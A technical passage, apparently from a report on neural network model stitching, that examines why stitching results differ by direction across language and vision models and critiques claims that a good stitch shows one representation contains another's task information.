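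Several random seeds are necessary because one training run can miss a good stitch layer. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitch layers between the same two networks from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Some random starts got stuck in poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. The researchers describe a stitched network's performance as only a lower bound on what is possible, so a gap between directions may mean that training went badly in one of them.

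Small gaps between directions need particular caution. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, and used task-loss training to stitch layers within each network. A layer should be its own best replacement, but it ranked first only 64% of the time in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers.

Researchers should also try more than one kind of stitch layer and more than one training method. When Mai and colleagues stitched at layer 6 from a random starting point, the hybrid with SigLIP2 as sender scored 50.7% and the one with DINOv2 as sender scored 39.4%. When they first trained the stitch layer to reproduce the receiver's final features, the order reversed, with 59.8% for DINOv2 as sender and 53.8% for SigLIP2. The networks, the cut and the form of the stitch layer were the same both times, so a researcher who used only one training method could have named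 either network as the better sender, depending on the method.

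## Does the asymmetry appear in language models and large vision models?

Stitching results also depend on direction in language models and large vision models, but the stronger network is not always the better sender. Self-stitches help explain why, because they show how well each receiver performs when its own features pass through the same kind of stitch layer.

### Language models with different activation functions

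Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, stitched small transformers that differ in their activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer. The two functions are

$$\text{GeLU}(x)\approx x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(1.7x),\qquad \text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x).$$

GeLU treats each neuron separately, letting large positive values through and suppressing negative ones. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by a share that depends on all the neurons in the layer, so large values grow at the expense of small ones. Elhage and colleagues introduced SoLU in 2022 to make individual neurons easier to interpret and found that SoLU models did about as well as GeLU models on a range of tasks. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether the two kinds of models had different internal representations anyway.

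They used models with three layers (9.4 million parameters) and four layers (13 million). They cut each model at its residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer adds to. The stitch layer was a linear map plus a constant, with a normalisation step, and they trained it for 2,000 steps to predict the next token. The training and test text both came from the validation part of the Pile, a large text collection.

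Brown and colleagues found that feeding GeLU features into a SoLU model hurt performance less than feeding SoLU features into a GeLU model, at every layer they tested and in both model sizes. They suggested that GeLU representations may contain "strictly more useful information" for predicting text, perhaps because SoLU reduces a layer's effective capacity. They also saw a possible analogy with the 2021 width experiments, but the two models in each pair here presumably have the same width, so a rank limit on the stitch layer can't explain the difference.

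### Is the GeLU model a better sender or a harder receiver?

Brown and colleagues also stitched each model to itself. In principle, a self-stitch should have no penalty, because the stitch layer only has to pass its input through unchanged. Any penalty therefore indicates how hard it is to train a stitch layer for that model. The self-stitches did best, with SoLU into SoLU ahead of GeLU into GeLU, followed by GeLU into SoLU and then SoLU into GeLU.

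Brown and colleagues concluded that SoLU models are easier to stitch, but that difficulty in training could not fully explain the mixed penalties. That seems right for the size of the penalties, but difficulty in training could still explain why one direction was better than the other, because the better direction also had the easier receiver.

We can separate the two explanations with a simple model. Suppose that a hybrid's loss is the sum of a term for the receiver, $r$, a term for the sender, $s$, and a fixed cost $m$ whenever the two models differ. The extra loss from replacing a receiver's own features with foreign ones is then

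$$L(\text{SoLU}\to\text{GeLU})-L(\text{GeLU}\to\text{GeLU})=s_{\text{SoLU}}-s_{\text{GeLU}}+m,$$

$$L(\text{GeLU}\to\text{SoLU})-L(\text{SoLU}\to\text{SoLU})=s_{\text{GeLU}}-s_{\text{SoLU}}+m.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the receiver terms and leaves $2(s_{\text{SoLU}}-s_{\text{GeLU}})$, which is positive only if GeLU is the better sender. So GeLU is the better sender only if the gap between the two mixed hybrids is larger than the gap between the two self-stitches.

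For example, suppose the losses in the order above were 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.1. The loss for GeLU into SoLU would be 0.2 lower than for SoLU into GeLU, which matches the direction of the experiment's result. But foreign features would raise each receiver's loss by the same 0.3, so neither model would be the better sender, and the whole asymmetry would come from the GeLU model being a harder receiver. If SoLU into GeLU had a loss of 4.3 instead, foreign features would raise the GeLU receiver's loss by 0.5, and GeLU would be the better sender.

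The order alone does not distinguish these cases, and Brown and colleagues plotted the losses without stating their values. Under this model, the order implies that GeLU is the harder receiver. An easier receiver alone could therefore explain the direction, although GeLU may also have been the better sender.

The word "strictly" is also a problem because GeLU into SoLU did worse than SoLU into SoLU. If GeLU representations contained everything in the SoLU ones in a form that the stitch layer could extract, GeLU into SoLU should have done at least as well. The analogy with width fails here too, because the wide senders of 2021 improved their narrow receivers.

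The self-stitch control is imperfect. A normalisation step removes each token's overall scale, so a stitch layer that includes one cannot copy its input exactly, however well it trains. If GeLU models rely more on that scale than SoLU models do, their self-stitch would perform worse for a reason unrelated to training. Brown and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not extend to much larger models.

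### Language models of different sizes and families

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger models of the same family near the middle or about three-quarters of the way through. They used linear maps plus a constant, trained mainly to reproduce the receiver's activations. The losses below are for next-token prediction, so lower is better.

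| Smaller and larger model | Intact smaller | Intact larger | Smaller sends to larger | Larger sends to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

No larger sender improved a smaller receiver. Chen and colleagues express each hybrid's loss relative to that of the intact receiver. By this measure, the larger model is the better sender in all three pairs. In the Pythia pair, the loss rises by 17% when the larger model sends and by 27% when the smaller one does. By raw loss, however, the smaller sender produces the better hybrid in the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, and the larger sender does so only in the Gemma pair.

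The lack of improvement is less surprising given that the stitch layer was trained to reproduce the receiver's activations. A perfect reproduction would give exactly the receiver's own loss, and errors will usually make the loss worse. Training on the task loss does not push the stitch layer to match those activations, so these results do not contradict the "more is better" effect.

Two papers from 2026 report results in both directions between language models of different families. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found a large asymmetry in favour of strong senders. They fitted a linear map from one model's final hidden state to the other's, then used the receiver's output head, the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for words, to choose the answer. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 70% and Gemma 3 270M alone scored 22%.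 Qwen's states read through Gemma's head scored 68%, while Gemma's states read through Qwen's head scored 21%.

Measured by the stitching penalty, Gemma gained 46 points as a receiver and Qwen lost 49. But each hybrid scored within two points of its sender. This is an extreme case of the end-point effect, because only the receiver's output head remains. The result is consistent with Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that the sender's capacity is the limiting factor, but it provides little evidence about whether the models' intermediate representations are compatible.

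The results are harder to interpret for a pair of models closer in strength. In the main comparison, Llama 3 8B, which scored 58% alone, fell to 48% through Qwen's head, while Qwen scored 68% through Llama's. In a second test with the cut at the same place, the hybrids scored 58% and 70%, the same as their senders alone. With only 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points, and the score for Llama through Qwen's head differed by ten points between the two tests, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

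That second test also tried earlier cuts. With the cut one block before the end, Qwen sending to Llama still scored 67%, but Llama sending to Qwen dropped to 0%. Both directions scored 0% with cuts a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Gorbett and Jana take this as evidence that linear compatibility exists only near the output. However, their description of the test mentions the receiver's output head but not its remaining blocks. If they skipped those blocks, the zeros may mean only that an output head cannot decode states from the middle of a network. Chen and colleagues did run the remaining layers and got working hybrids from cuts in the middle of GPT-2, though the models were from one family.

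Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) provide a better-controlled comparison in *NinaXander*. They joined a transformer, Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size state forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Both models have 32 layers, represent each token with 4,096 numbers and use the same tokenizer, so neither width nor a mismatch between tokens favours one direction. They used a single nonlinear adapter as the stitch layer at every depth. It passed each representation through a common space and was trained partly to reconstruct each model's own activations, which provides a self-stitch for each model.

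Kotama and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the receiver's activations the adapter recovered, with 1 as perfect recovery.

| Receiver | From its own activations | From the other model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV | 0.695 | 0.590 | 0.105 |
| Pythia | 0.711 | 0.559 | 0.152 |

Receiving the other model's features hurt Pythia more than RWKV. By the same reasoning as for GeLU and SoLU, this makes Pythia, the stronger model at answering questions, a slightly better sender. Kotama and colleagues chose the version of their adapter that best recovered Pythia's activations, which favored the direction that came out worse, so their choice doesn't explain the difference. Still, they trained only one adapter, and recovering activations is not the same as performing the task. On science questions, none of the hybrids matched Pythia alone, and only one significantly beat RWKV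 alone, on one of two question sets.

The type of stitch layer also mattered more when RWKV was the sender. Replacing the adapter with a linear map plus a constant lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points with RWKV as sender, but never changed it by more than 3.4 points with Pythia as sender. The two kinds of map also differed in their training data and objectives, so flexibility may not be the only cause. Still, testing only linear maps would have shown a much larger asymmetry.

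### Large vision models

Besides DINOv2 and SigLIP2, Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. All four models have 24 layers. The main test used the satellite images, which come from fMoW, a dataset with 62 categories such as airfields and ports. The researchers used 14,260 images for training and 1,612 for testing.

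Their stitch layer was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two linear maps and a nonlinear step between them. They first trained it to make the receiver's final output match the intact receiver's for each image, then trained it on the labels. The self-stitches used the same MLP and the same two training stages.

| Sender → receiver | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 41.5% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
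| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | 50.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

The 59.8% figure for DINOv2 as sender at layer 6 is uncertain because Mai and colleagues report 55.8% for the same combination in two other tables. With either figure, both mixed hybrids beat both self-stitches at all three cuts.

This result implies that DINOv2's and SigLIP2's representations partially overlap, with each carrying some task information that the other lacks. If the two were the same, or if DINOv2's contained everything useful in SigLIP2's, then SigLIP2's features could not give the DINOv2 receiver anything that its own features lacked, and the hybrid should not beat DINOv2's self-stitch. At layer 14, the hybrid beat it by almost ten points. The same argument in reverse rules out SigLIP2's representation containing everything useful in DINOv2's.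 Mai and colleagues similarly suggest that stitching combines complementary strengths.

At layer 22, most of the gain comes from test images that only one of the two self-stitches got right. DINOv2's self-stitch alone was right on 164 images, and SigLIP2's alone on 149. On these 313 images, each mixed hybrid was right 62% of the time, compared with 52% for DINOv2's self-stitch and 48% for SigLIP2's. On the remaining images, gains and losses nearly cancelled. With SigLIP2 as sender, the hybrid got 47 images right that both self-stitches had missed, and missed 40 that both had got right. With DINOv2 as sender, the figures were 54 and 52.

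So the hybrids did better mainly by getting the right answer when the two models disagreed, as we would expect from combining two partly independent sources of evidence. They beat DINOv2's self-stitch by 37 images in one stitching direction and 31 in the other. Both margins are about two standard errors from zero, before allowing for variation between training runs. Disagreement alone is weaker evidence for partial overlap, because two copies of one network trained from different starting weights would also disagree on some images.

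The pattern was less regular on other data. On FGVC-Aircraft, a set of photographs of 102 aircraft models, the hybrid with DINOv2 as sender scored 87.6% at layer 14, just below SigLIP2's self-stitch at 88.1%. At layer 22, the hybrid with SigLIP2 as sender scored 91.0%, just below DINOv2's 91.2%.

### How far the MLP and the self-stitches can be trusted

The argument for partial overlap assumes that the self-stitches are fair baselines, and there are reasons to doubt this. With suitable weights, an MLP can pass its input through unchanged, so a self-stitch should be able to match the intact model. But at layer 6, the stitch layer made both models worse. DINOv2's self-stitch scored 41.5%, against 46.7% for a linear classifier on the intact model, and SigLIP2's scored 50.5%, against 53.5%.

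The results at layer 14 raise a different doubt. Mai and colleagues tested ten mixed hybrids, covering five of the six possible pairs in both directions, and all ten (65.0% to 70.7%) beat all four self-stitches (59.7% to 63.9%). Perhaps every pair of models is complementary, even DINOv2 and DINOv3, which come from the same line of models and were trained in similar ways. But self-stitches may also be at a disadvantage, because they can solve the first stage of training by simply copying, which may be a poor starting point for the second. Mai and colleagues speculate that some mismatch between sender and receiver helps.

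A useful control would be to stitch together two copies of one model trained from different starting weights. The copies should contain nearly the same information, so if their hybrid also beat both self-stitches, we wouldn't need a difference in information to explain the gain from stitching DINOv2 and SigLIP2.

The MLP is another source of uncertainty. It is a small network that learns from the labels, and it can compute functions that a linear stitch layer cannot, such as responding only when two features are both present. Giving the self-stitches the same MLP controls for its size, but not for how much use it can make of different inputs. It might compute something from SigLIP2's features that neither model represents in a form its own later layers can use. The information would still come from SigLIP2's representation, but the stitch layer would have extracted it.

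The hybrids beat both models in both directions only after the second stage of training, in which the MLP learned from the labels. Mai and colleagues also tested hybrids after the first stage, in which the stitch layer is trained without labels, by training a linear classifier on the hybrid's output. With DINOv2 as sender, accuracy ranged from 51.0% to 56.1% across six cuts and exceeded SigLIP2's 53.5% at three of them. With SigLIP2 as sender, it ranged from 43.3% to 50.8%, often above DINOv2's 46.7% but always below SigLIP2's 53.5%.

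These first-stage results also reverse the usual asymmetry. In an appendix, Mai and colleagues note that feature matching works better from a weaker sender to a stronger receiver than the reverse. This follows from the objective, because a stitch layer that learns to imitate the receiver should produce a hybrid about as good as the receiver, so the stronger receiver gives the better hybrid. The results for Pythia and GPT-2 show the same pattern.

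### CLIP as sender and as receiver

CLIP was the weakest of the four models in Mai and colleagues' tests, and its results come closest to the asymmetry found in the 2021 experiments.

| Sender → receiver | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP → CLIP | 48.5% | 63.1% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 41.5% | 59.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | 50.5% | 62.0% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
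| CLIP → DINOv2 | 53.1% | 65.8% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| DINOv2 → CLIP | 54.1% | 68.1% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| CLIP → SigLIP2 | 48.3% | 68.9% | 65.4% | 62.9% |
| SigLIP2 → CLIP | 59.8% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 71.9% |

At layer 22, DINOv2 and SigLIP2 each scored six points below their own self-stitch when CLIP was the sender. When CLIP was the receiver, it scored 11 points above its own self-stitch with either partner. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender may discard information that a stronger receiver cannot recover, while a strong sender preserves enough for even a weak receiver to use.

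That account fits the late cuts but not the earlier ones. At layer 14, CLIP's features improved both stronger receivers, by 6 points for DINOv2 and 7 for SigLIP2. The features were still useful to stronger models at that depth, so CLIP's loss on satellite images seems to have occurred between layers 14 and 18. Its own self-stitch fell over the same layers, from 63.1% to 59.6%. Calling the whole model a "weak sender" is therefore misleading, because CLIP was a good sender at layer 14 and had become a poor one by layer 18.

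The end-point effect also accounts for part of the late asymmetry. At layer 22 of 24, hybrids with CLIP as sender scored close to CLIP's own 60.7%, almost regardless of the receiver. With SigLIP2 as sender, the hybrid scored 71.9% with CLIP's last layers and 72.2% with DINOv2's.

### When the stitch fails because of training

Cuts near the input give the clearest evidence that two models can be compatible even when a stitch between them performs badly. Mai and colleagues used an MLP to connect DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2. When they trained the MLP on the labels alone, the hybrid scored 25.1%. SigLIP2 could still use DINOv2's early features, because the hybrid reached 51.7% when they first trained the same MLP to match SigLIP2's final output. A linear classifier on intact SigLIP2 scored 53.5%.

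Both attempts used the same frozen models and the same family of stitch layers, so a good stitch layer must already have existed when training on the labels failed to find one. The stitching penalty was 28 points on the first attempt and 2 on the second, although the smallest achievable penalty for this pair and cut was the same both times.

Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between the labels and the stitch layer. The training signal has to pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitch layer, which holds the only trainable weights. A randomly initialized stitch layer sends the receiver activations unlike any it processed during its own training, so the signal that comes back may be of little help. The first stage of training brings the stitch layer close to a working solution before training on the labels begins.

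Matching the receiver's activations at the cut was less reliable. Alone, with a linear classifier trained on the output, it scored 49.4% at layer 2, but the score fell to 33.1% after further training on the labels. Small errors at the cut can grow as they pass through the frozen layers, and Mai and colleagues found that matching activations there often left the final outputs far from the receiver's.

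The same two models also show how a failure of this kind can create an asymmetry. With a linear stitch layer at layer 2, the score was 26.1% with DINOv2 as sender and 50.3% with SigLIP2 as sender, a gap of 24 points. With the MLP, the scores were 51.7% and 53.8%, a gap of 2 points. The linear result could reflect a limit on what a linear map can do, or another training failure, since Mai and colleagues' MLP also fell short in places. At layer 6 with SigLIP2 as sender, the linear layer scored 56.4% and the MLP 53.8%, even though a sufficiently wide MLP can imitate any linear map on the activations it receives.

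## Does a successful stitch show that the sender contains the receiver's information?

A successful stitch does not show that the sender contains the receiver's information. Two networks can stitch perfectly in both directions even though each has task information that the other lacks. A stitching penalty compares the hybrid's score with the intact receiver's score. Containment depends on what could be learned from both representations together, and stitching never uses them together.

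If the sender contains the receiver's information, a flexible enough stitch layer will produce a good stitch, but a good stitch does not imply that the sender contains that information. Almudévar and Ortega's formal account of stitching differs on this point, treating containment and a perfect stitch as equivalent.

### Containment as a formula

We write $Y$ for the correct label, $Z_1$ for the sender's activations at the cut and $Z_2$ for the receiver's own activations at its cut. The entropy $H(Y\mid Z_1)$ is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once we know $Z_1$, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is also the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach from $Z_1$. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers, and for each example it equals $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave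 to the correct label.

The task information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is the further drop in uncertainty when we see both:

$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=H(Y\mid Z_1)-H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2).$$

If this is zero, the sender contains the receiver's information about the task, and Almudévar and Ortega call $Z_1$ a "Markov blanket" between $Z_2$ and $Y$. They call two representations functionally similar if each contains the other's information about the task.

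Whether one representation contains another's information depends on the task. Two networks could carry the same information about whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle but different information about the species. However, if one representation contains another's information about the species, it also contains the other's information about any coarser grouping of species.

The main theorem assumes that the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of $Z_2$. In that case, $Z_1$ contains $Z_2$'s task information if and only if $Z_1$ is "perfectly stitchable" into the receiver, meaning that some stitch layer gives the hybrid the same cross-entropy as the intact receiver. The definition requires equal losses, but the proof also works when the hybrid's loss is lower, and it is more sensible to read the definition as allowing this.

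### From containment to a good stitch

Suppose the sender does contain the receiver's task information. For each input, compute $z_1$ and then draw a receiver activation at random from $p(z_2\mid z_1)$, the distribution of receiver activations among inputs with that $z_1$. The drawn activation and the label then have the joint distribution

$$\sum_{z_1}p(z_1)\,p(y\mid z_1)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)=\sum_{z_1}p(z_1)\,p(y,z_2\mid z_1)=p(y,z_2).$$

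The first equality uses containment, which makes the label and $z_2$ independent given $z_1$. The receiver's later layers therefore get the same joint distribution of activations and labels as in the intact network, so their expected loss is unchanged.

A stitch layer does not draw at random, but it can do at least as well as the random draw. For each $z_1$, the expected loss of the random draw is an average over the possible values of $z_2$, and at least one of these values has a loss no higher than that average. A stitch layer that always picks such a value has a penalty of at most zero. This argument holds for any loss and any receiver, even one that uses its own features badly.

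Almudévar and Ortega prove this direction differently and claim slightly too much. They assume that a sufficiently flexible stitch layer lets the hybrid extract everything in $Z_1$ and reach the loss $H(Y\mid Z_1)$. But the receiver's later layers are frozen and may be unable to output the probabilities that the sender's features justify. For example, if those layers were trained on unreliable features, they may never give any class more than 80% probability, even when the sender's features justify 95%. The penalty is still at most zero, but the hybrid's loss may be well above $H(Y\mid Z_1)$.

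A positive penalty is therefore evidence that the sender does not contain the receiver's information, provided that the stitch layer can represent the necessary map and training can find it. Either condition can fail, as we saw with linear stitch layers and with the shallow stitches between large vision models.

### Two networks with different mistakes

A small example shows that the reverse implication fails. Two networks classify images into two equally common classes, and each network's activation at the cut is a single bit, its guess at the class. Each guess is wrong on 20% of images, and the errors are independent. Of every 100 images, both networks are right on 64, only the first on 16, only the second on 16, and neither on 4. Each network's later layers give 80% probability to the class indicated by the bit, which is the best possible prediction from that bit alone.

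A stitch layer that simply copies the bit gives a hybrid with 20% error and the same cross-entropy as the intact receiver. The penalty is zero in both directions. Now compute what the second bit adds to the first. Write

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

for the uncertainty about a guess that is wrong with probability $p$. With the first bit alone, the remaining uncertainty is $h(0.2)=0.722$ bits. With both bits, there are two cases. On 68% of images the networks agree, and they are wrong on 4 images out of 68, which leaves $h(4/68)=0.323$ bits. On the other 32% they disagree, and since both are equally reliable, a full bit of uncertainty remains. So

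$$H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2)=0.68\times 0.323+0.32\times 1\approx 0.539,$$

$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)\approx 0.722-0.539\approx 0.18\text{ bits}.$$

On its own, the second bit gives $1-0.722=0.278$ bits of information about the label. About two-thirds of that is new to someone who already has the first bit, even though the stitches are perfect.

The same construction can produce the whole "more is better" pattern. Suppose the strong network $S$ is wrong on 5% of images and the weak network $W$ on 20%, again independently. When $S$ sends to $W$, the hybrid has 5% error, a penalty of −15 points. When $W$ sends to $S$, the hybrid has 20% error, a penalty of +15 points. These results would naturally suggest that the strong network has everything the weak one has and more.

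But the weak network still adds something. The two agree on 77% of images and are then wrong on 1 in 77. They disagree on 23%, and the weak network is right on 4 of those 23. Hence

$$H(Y\mid S)=h(0.05)\approx 0.286,$$

$$H(Y\mid S,W)=0.77\times h(1/77)+0.23\times h(4/23)\approx 0.230,$$

and the weak network adds about 0.06 bits.

Suppose instead that the weak network's bit is the strong network's bit, flipped at random with probability 1/6. This would be real containment with the same error rates, since the weak network's error rate is still $0.95\times\tfrac16+0.05\times\tfrac56=0.20$. For 600 images, the expected counts are as follows.

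| Outcome | Weak bit is a noisy copy of the strong bit | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 475 | 456 |
| Only the strong network right | 95 | 114 |
| Only the weak network right | 5 | 24 |
| Neither right | 25 | 6 |

In the first column, the strong network is right on 95% of the images where the two networks agree (475 of 500) and on 95% of those where they disagree (95 of 100). This is a case of containment, because the weak network's answer gives no reason to trust the strong one more or less. With independent errors, the strong network is right on 98.7% of the images where they agree and 82.6% of those where they disagree, so the weak network's answer is informative.

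Stitching gives −15 and +15 points in both columns. With task-loss training, the best loss for a hybrid depends on how the sender's activations relate to the label and on what the receiver's later layers do, but not on how the two networks' activations vary together from image to image. Containment is defined by that joint variation, so more data, more random seeds or a better stitch layer would not help.

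### Does an assumption exclude the example?

To prove the reverse direction, Almudévar and Ortega begin with a hybrid that does at least as well as the intact receiver, whose later layers are optimal. It follows, correctly, that

$$H(Y\mid Z_1)\le H(Y\mid Z_2).$$

They then conclude that $Z_2$ adds nothing to $Z_1$, but this does not follow. The inequality compares the two representations separately, whereas containment requires $H(Y\mid Z_1)=H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2)$, and the proof contains no argument about the pair $(Z_1,Z_2)$.

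The stated assumptions allow the example with two 20% errors. The later layers are optimal for their own bit, and the stitch layer can be any function from one bit to one bit. The basic definition allows a representation to be a random function of the input, but Almudévar and Ortega also list deterministic encoders among the constraints on their proofs. The example works with deterministic encoders too. In a fixed collection of 100 images, each image can have one fixed label, and each network can always give the same answer for the same image. The errors are independent only in that the image counts are 64, 16, 16 and 4.

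For the same reason, good stitches in both directions do not establish functional similarity. In the example, an optimal predictor would reach different conclusions from the two representations on 32 of 100 images.

The proof would work if we also assumed that one representation is computed from the other, as with two layers of the same network. Suppose the later layer $Z_1$ is a function of the earlier layer $Z_2$. Then $Z_1$ adds no information about $Y$ beyond $Z_2$, so $H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2)=H(Y\mid Z_2)$. If a stitch from $Z_1$ also gives $H(Y\mid Z_1)\le H(Y\mid Z_2)$, then $Z_2$ adds no information about $Y$ beyond $Z_1$. This argument covers stitching between different depths of one network, but not between two networks trained separately.

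Very accurate senders are another partial exception. Whatever the receiver adds cannot exceed the uncertainty that the sender leaves, because

$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)\le H(Y\mid Z_1).$$

If the best predictor from the sender's activations has a loss of 0.02 bits, the receiver can add at most 0.02 bits of information about the target. Containment is then nearly true, but we would know this from the sender's loss without stitching.

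### Reproducing the receiver's activations

Feature matching compares the two networks image by image, so it can provide evidence that task-loss training cannot. If a stitch layer reproduced $Z_2$ exactly from $Z_1$ on every input, $Z_2$ would be a function of $Z_1$ and would contain no information that $Z_1$ lacks. In the example with independent errors, no stitch layer can reproduce $Z_2$ exactly, because the sender's bit does not reveal which images the receiver gets wrong.

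Real stitch layers only come close, and closeness has a price that depends on the receiver. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, bound the price for squared-error loss. Let $R_2$ be the intact receiver's loss, $A$ the mean squared error with which the best stitch layer reproduces the receiver's activations, and $\kappa$ the largest factor by which the receiver's later layers can magnify a difference between two inputs. Their bound simplifies to

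$$\text{stitched loss}\le\big(\sqrt{R_2}+\kappa\sqrt{A}\big)^2.$$

With $R_2=0.04$, $A=0.01$ and $\kappa=2$, the hybrid's loss is at most 0.16, four times the receiver's own. With $\kappa=10$, the bound rises to 1.44 and is of little use. This fits Mai and colleagues' finding that small errors at a shallow cut can grow as they pass through the frozen layers.

A poor match does not rule out containment either. The receiver's activations may include much that is unrelated to the labels, such as the exact shade of the background, and a sender could lack all of that and still have all the task information. Insulla and colleagues note that alignment implies good stitching, but the reverse need not hold. Almudévar and Ortega found the same pattern in trained networks. When one layer could reproduce nearly all of the variance in another, the hybrid almost always kept more than 95% of the receiver's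 accuracy, but many hybrids also did so when the layer could reproduce only a small share.

### Usable information

So far, information has meant everything that an unlimited predictor could extract. This definition is too broad for neural networks. If every image produces slightly different activations, nearly every representation would contain nearly every other's information. An unlimited predictor could recover the image from almost any layer, even one with random weights, and then work out the label.

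Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited predictor with a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss within the family,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](y)\big],$$

and the usable information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)$, is the amount by which this loss falls below the best that the same family can do without seeing any input. The family must also satisfy "optional ignorance", which means that a predictor may ignore what it sees, as a linear classifier can by setting weights to zero. This ensures that extra input never counts as negative information.

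Computation can create usable information, but it cannot create ordinary information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its decrypted version carry the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the decrypted version. Similarly, a network's layers turn pixels into features from which a simple classifier can predict the class.

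Almudévar and Ortega use this framework to replace the unlimited stitch layer with a realistic one. Let $h_2$ be the receiver's frozen later layers and $\mathcal{S}$ the permitted stitch layers. Their family contains $h_2$, which reads the receiver's activations, and every hybrid $h_2\circ s$, which reads the sender's. In this report's notation, with cross-entropy as the loss, they obtain

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\big(0,\ \text{penalty}(1\to 2)\big).$$

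The algebra is correct, but taking the maximum hides the "more is better" effect. The formula measures only what a sender fails to supply, so a sender that removes most of the receiver's errors gets zero, the same as one that exactly matches the receiver's own features.

The family also has no predictor that combines the two representations, since each member reads either $Z_1$ or $Z_2$. With both available, the appendix therefore takes the smaller of the two separate losses, so what it calls conditional information is a difference of scores. Almudévar and Ortega say that usable information recovers the standard definition when the family is unrestricted, but this family stays restricted even if $\mathcal S$ contains every possible function. In the example with two 20% errors, this difference is zero, while the conditional mutual information is 0.18 bits.

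For the strong and weak networks, the two quantities differ in both directions.

| Question | Penalty formula | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| What does the weak network add to the strong one? | 0 bits | 0.06 bits |
| What does the strong network add to the weak one? | 0.64 bits | 0.49 bits |

The 0.64 is too high because the strong network's later layers treat every bit as 95% reliable, while the weak network's bits are only 80% reliable. That overconfidence adds 0.20 bits to the loss, which the formula counts as missing information.

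For experiments, Almudévar and Ortega use the lower of the two accuracy ratios discussed earlier, one for each direction, as a similarity score. Two networks with independent 20% errors score 1, the value for identical representations. The strong and weak networks have ratios of 1.19 (95/80) and 0.84 (80/95), so they score 0.84, which again doesn't show the gain. The score can show a gain only if both ratios are above 1, as they were for some hybrids of DINOv2 and SigLIP2.

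Using the result from the worse stitching direction is a reasonable way to avoid calling two networks similar because of one good stitch. But it doesn't show which representation is richer or whether either contains the other.

### What 12,459 stitches tested

Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 14 network designs and six image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They stitched networks only to others of the same type, using linear maps for fully connected networks and 1×1 convolutions for convolutional ones. All the networks learned from labels, and none was a transformer.

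The 58 networks correspond to one for each combination of design and dataset that Almudévar and Ortega used. Their layer counts give the total of 12,459 stitches if every selected layer sends to every selected layer in its group, including itself. That makes 353 stitches of a layer to itself and 6,053 two-way comparisons between different layers. By the same count, 2,949 stitches, nearly a quarter, join two layers of the same network. Some of the differences between directions therefore cluster near zero automatically, and they attribute this clustering to neighbouring layers with almost identical representations.

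The researchers attribute the large differences to information loss. This is plausible for cuts in a single network, since the later layer depends only on the earlier one and cannot contain information that the earlier one lacks. For cuts in different networks, the experiment shows that stitching is often asymmetric but does not show why. A limited stitch layer, a gap in baseline accuracy or poor training could also produce a large difference, and the researchers did not train predictors on both representations to separate these causes.

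They also used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 larger groups, to check whether similarity depends on the task. Similarity scores for the same networks were consistently higher for the 20 groups than for the 100 classes, with rare exceptions near the top of the scale. This supports the point that a claim of containment needs to specify the task. For example, a sender may supply everything a receiver needs to recognise a flower but not what it needs to tell a rose from a tulip.

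### Dominance

The 5% bit is better than the 20% bit in a sense introduced by *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), although it does not contain the 20% bit. In that paper, an "experiment" is any observation whose distribution depends on an unknown state of the world. Here, the state is the label and the observation is a representation.

One representation dominates another if adding noise to the first can give it the same statistical relation to the label as the second. Formally, there must be a random map $T$ such that

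$$p(z_2\mid y)=\sum_{z_1}T(z_2\mid z_1)\,p(z_1\mid y).$$

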